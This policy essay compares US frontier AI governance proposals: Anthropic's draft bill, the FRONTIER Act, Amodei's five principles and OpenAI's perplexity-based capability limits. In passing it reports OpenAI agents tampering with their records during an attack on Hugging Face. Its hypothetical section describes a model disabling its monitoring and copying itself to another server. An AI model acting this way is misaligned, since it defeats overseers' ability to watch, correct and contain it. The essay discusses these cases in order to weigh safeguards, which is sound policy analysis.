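The burden of proof is the most important difference. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to make its own detailed case to the court, even if an evaluator had already found the model dangerous. Hashim (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluator. The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of not blocking it.

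Stanciuc reports that the draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. That rules out a bonus for a passing grade, but evaluators could still be lenient in the hope of being hired again. Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, expects that without licensing standards, evaluators would compete on price and on how little they bother their clients.

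Anthropic had a reason to want a judge involved. The FRONTIER Act would give an emergency power to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department used a confidential letter to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Hashim calls Anthropic's draft far too weak and sees it as the work of a company trying to protect itself from a capricious government, but he prefers its provisions on company security, escapes and automated AI research to those in the FRONTIER Act.

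Both texts would replace state laws such as California's SB 53. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026), who is the FRONTIER Act's lead sponsor, defends this as a way to avoid a patchwork of rules. Losing the state laws is easier to accept if the federal rules can improve, which is a point in favor of the FRONTIER Act. But the Act's flexibility depends on one new office, which would have to license verifiers, process their reports, review incidents, revise thresholds and advise on emergency orders. If Congress underfunded that office, developers could be left without effective state or federal supervision.

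After the leak, Anthropic conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

### Amodei's five principles

On November 30, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026) lists in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

1. Developers assess the risks of each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally. They disclose serious incidents and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
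2. Government agencies, or private organizations they license, test frontier models. The government can block a release or an internal training run that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
4. Developers wait before they use a much more capable new model to help build its successors.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

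These principles are much stricter than the draft Anthropic was circulating six weeks earlier. Evaluators would need a license, and the risk would only have to be unacceptable, not imminent. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

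But the principles are an outline, and the hardest disputes over the October draft concerned details. Amodei wants a defined administrative process before the government blocks a model, to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. He doesn't settle how long the process may take, or whether a developer must hold the model back until it ends, as a license would require.

The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei suggests a legal wait of 60 to 90 days and compares it to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic's experimental wait is 14 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the idea in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays were short because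 research continued with the previous AI system, which was only slightly worse.

Suppose, for example, that each new model makes research twice as fast as the one before. During a 60-day wait, the company does the work that the new model would have done in 30 days, so it loses 30 days. Over four generations of models, it loses 120 days.

Gould and Bostock's figures depend on the forecasting model's assumptions, but they suggest that the wait alone would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. The wait could still be useful if evaluators spent those 60 days testing the new model before developers used it to help build the next one. A law would also have to define "much more capable". Otherwise, a developer could avoid the wait by making many small upgrades.

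The fifth principle is the vaguest. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how anyone would enforce it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define it as moderating the time at which developers in a given country, or worldwide, reach a specified level of capability. They call their proposals tentative because they spent less than a week on them.

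In September Amodei suggested two options: limiting the computing power that developers use for research into more capable models, or blocking a model that passed a capability threshold until its safety and security caught up. Parekh explains that Amodei now prefers the second, run by a qualified agency, because it rewards developers for making models safer. Parekh thinks that this option, combined with the power to block training, would come close to a license to train.

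Capability is harder to measure than computing power, though. An agency can count chips before a training run begins, but it would have to forecast the model's capabilities or test them at intervals during training. Amodei has not said which capabilities would count or what safeguards would be enough.

Critics will ask why China would wait too. In response, Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with tighter controls on chips and better protection against theft. Lifland and colleagues add that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones somewhat, since they would have weaker American models to copy or steal. That effect reduces the disadvantage of acting alone, but it would not slow advances that Chinese researchers make on their own.

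Congress may take up some of these ideas soon, because Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January. Stanton quotes Steven Cohen of Columbia University, who expects President Trump to veto any regulation, and Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan, who thinks some Republicans may now cooperate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

### OpenAI's capability limits

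Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published its own proposal, signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. It would set limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

This puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas Anthropic's October draft put it on the government. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often will be with a new kind of model. If nobody can show whether a model is safe, OpenAI's rule holds it back and the October draft lets it go ahead.

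To measure capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Suppose a passage has *N* words and the model gave the correct words the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, and so on up to *p*ₙ. Then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes OpenAI describing perplexity as its "closest approximation of model IQ". A lower perplexity means a better model. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and if it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4.

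Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and doesn't require anyone to keep inventing harder exam questions, but it has serious weaknesses as a legal limit. It is an average over a body of text, so it may not reveal an unusual talent for hacking or deception. It also misses improvements that come from letting a model reason for longer. Companies usually want high benchmark scores, but a limit would give them a reason to make their models look less capable, and it is easy to make a model worse at predicting text. Further training can even do this by accident while making the model more useful.

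OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is a sensible place to start, since its own agents tampered with their records during the Hugging Face attack. But Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI also says society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but doesn't name an institution to make that decision. Stephen Downes, a Canadian education researcher, called OpenAI's essay a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if other developers adopt the idea and a legislature later enforces it, but until then any company can ignore the limit, including the one that most needs it.

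### A failed test a week before release

A hypothetical case shows how these schemes would work. A large American developer plans to release a model next Monday. Today an outside evaluator reports that in 3 of 100 trials, the model switched off its monitoring software and copied itself to another server. The developer thinks the test was unrealistic and wants to go ahead with the release.

| Scheme | Who learns of the failure, besides the developer and evaluator | Who can stop the release |
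|---|---|---|
| Enabling role | Nobody, unless the evaluator is a public body | Only the developer |
| Regulatory market | The private regulator | The private regulator, if the law gives it that power |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce, through required reports | The commerce secretary, if the risk is imminent |
| Anthropic's October draft | Commerce, if the evaluator thinks the risk is imminent | A federal court |
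| Amodei's principles | Embedded evaluators and probably a regulator | A government agency |
| OpenAI's limits | Unsettled | Unsettled |

Under the enabling role, the evaluator can only try to persuade the developer. If the evaluator is a public institute like Britain's, officials will know about the danger but have no power to act on it. A confidentiality agreement might prevent the evaluator from warning the public. A safe harbor doesn't help yet, because independent researchers can't use the model until Monday.

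In a regulatory market, the developer's private regulator could refuse to approve the release. The developer might then look for a more lenient regulator, so the law would have to bar it from switching until the dispute was resolved. The government would learn that a regulator was too lenient only by checking its work or after something went wrong.

The FRONTIER Act gives officials a better chance of hearing in time, though its rules would have to set deadlines shorter than a week. The secretary would then have to decide whether three escapes in a test amount to an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Even if the secretary decides they do not, releasing the model would break the law if the developer's own framework promises to hold back any model that fails such a test. A single violation would cost at most $1 million a day, about 7 percent of the daily revenue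 of a company that earns $5 billion a year, so some companies might choose to pay.

Under Anthropic's October draft, an evaluator that considered the risk imminent would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. If it took the full 72 hours, the department would have four days to prepare a case and persuade a judge. Courts can move that quickly in an emergency, but the developer would know far more about the model than the government's lawyers. An evaluator unsure whether the risk was imminent would not have to report it.

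Under Amodei's principles, embedded evaluators would probably find the problem sooner, because they would have been watching since training began. The agency could block the model without showing that disaster was close. But if it had to complete a month-long process first and the developer did not have to wait, the model would be on sale for three weeks before the decision.

Under OpenAI's plan, a failed test matters only if the model is above a threshold. In that case, the failure is strong evidence that the safeguards are insufficient, and the developer should hold the model back. The plan doesn't name anyone who could overrule the developer, whether the model is above or below the threshold.

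The developer may also be right that the test was unrealistic. A commerce secretary who acts within hours is more likely to stop a harmless model, as probably happened with Fable, while a judge who hears both sides is more likely to act too late. Acting too late is much worse if the model could cause an existential catastrophe, but the same officials will also use their powers against models that could not cause one.

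Stopping the release may not be enough, because the model is already running on the developer's computers, where engineers may be using it to write code. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. An order would also have to cover internal use, and someone inside the company would have to confirm that the developer had shut the model down.
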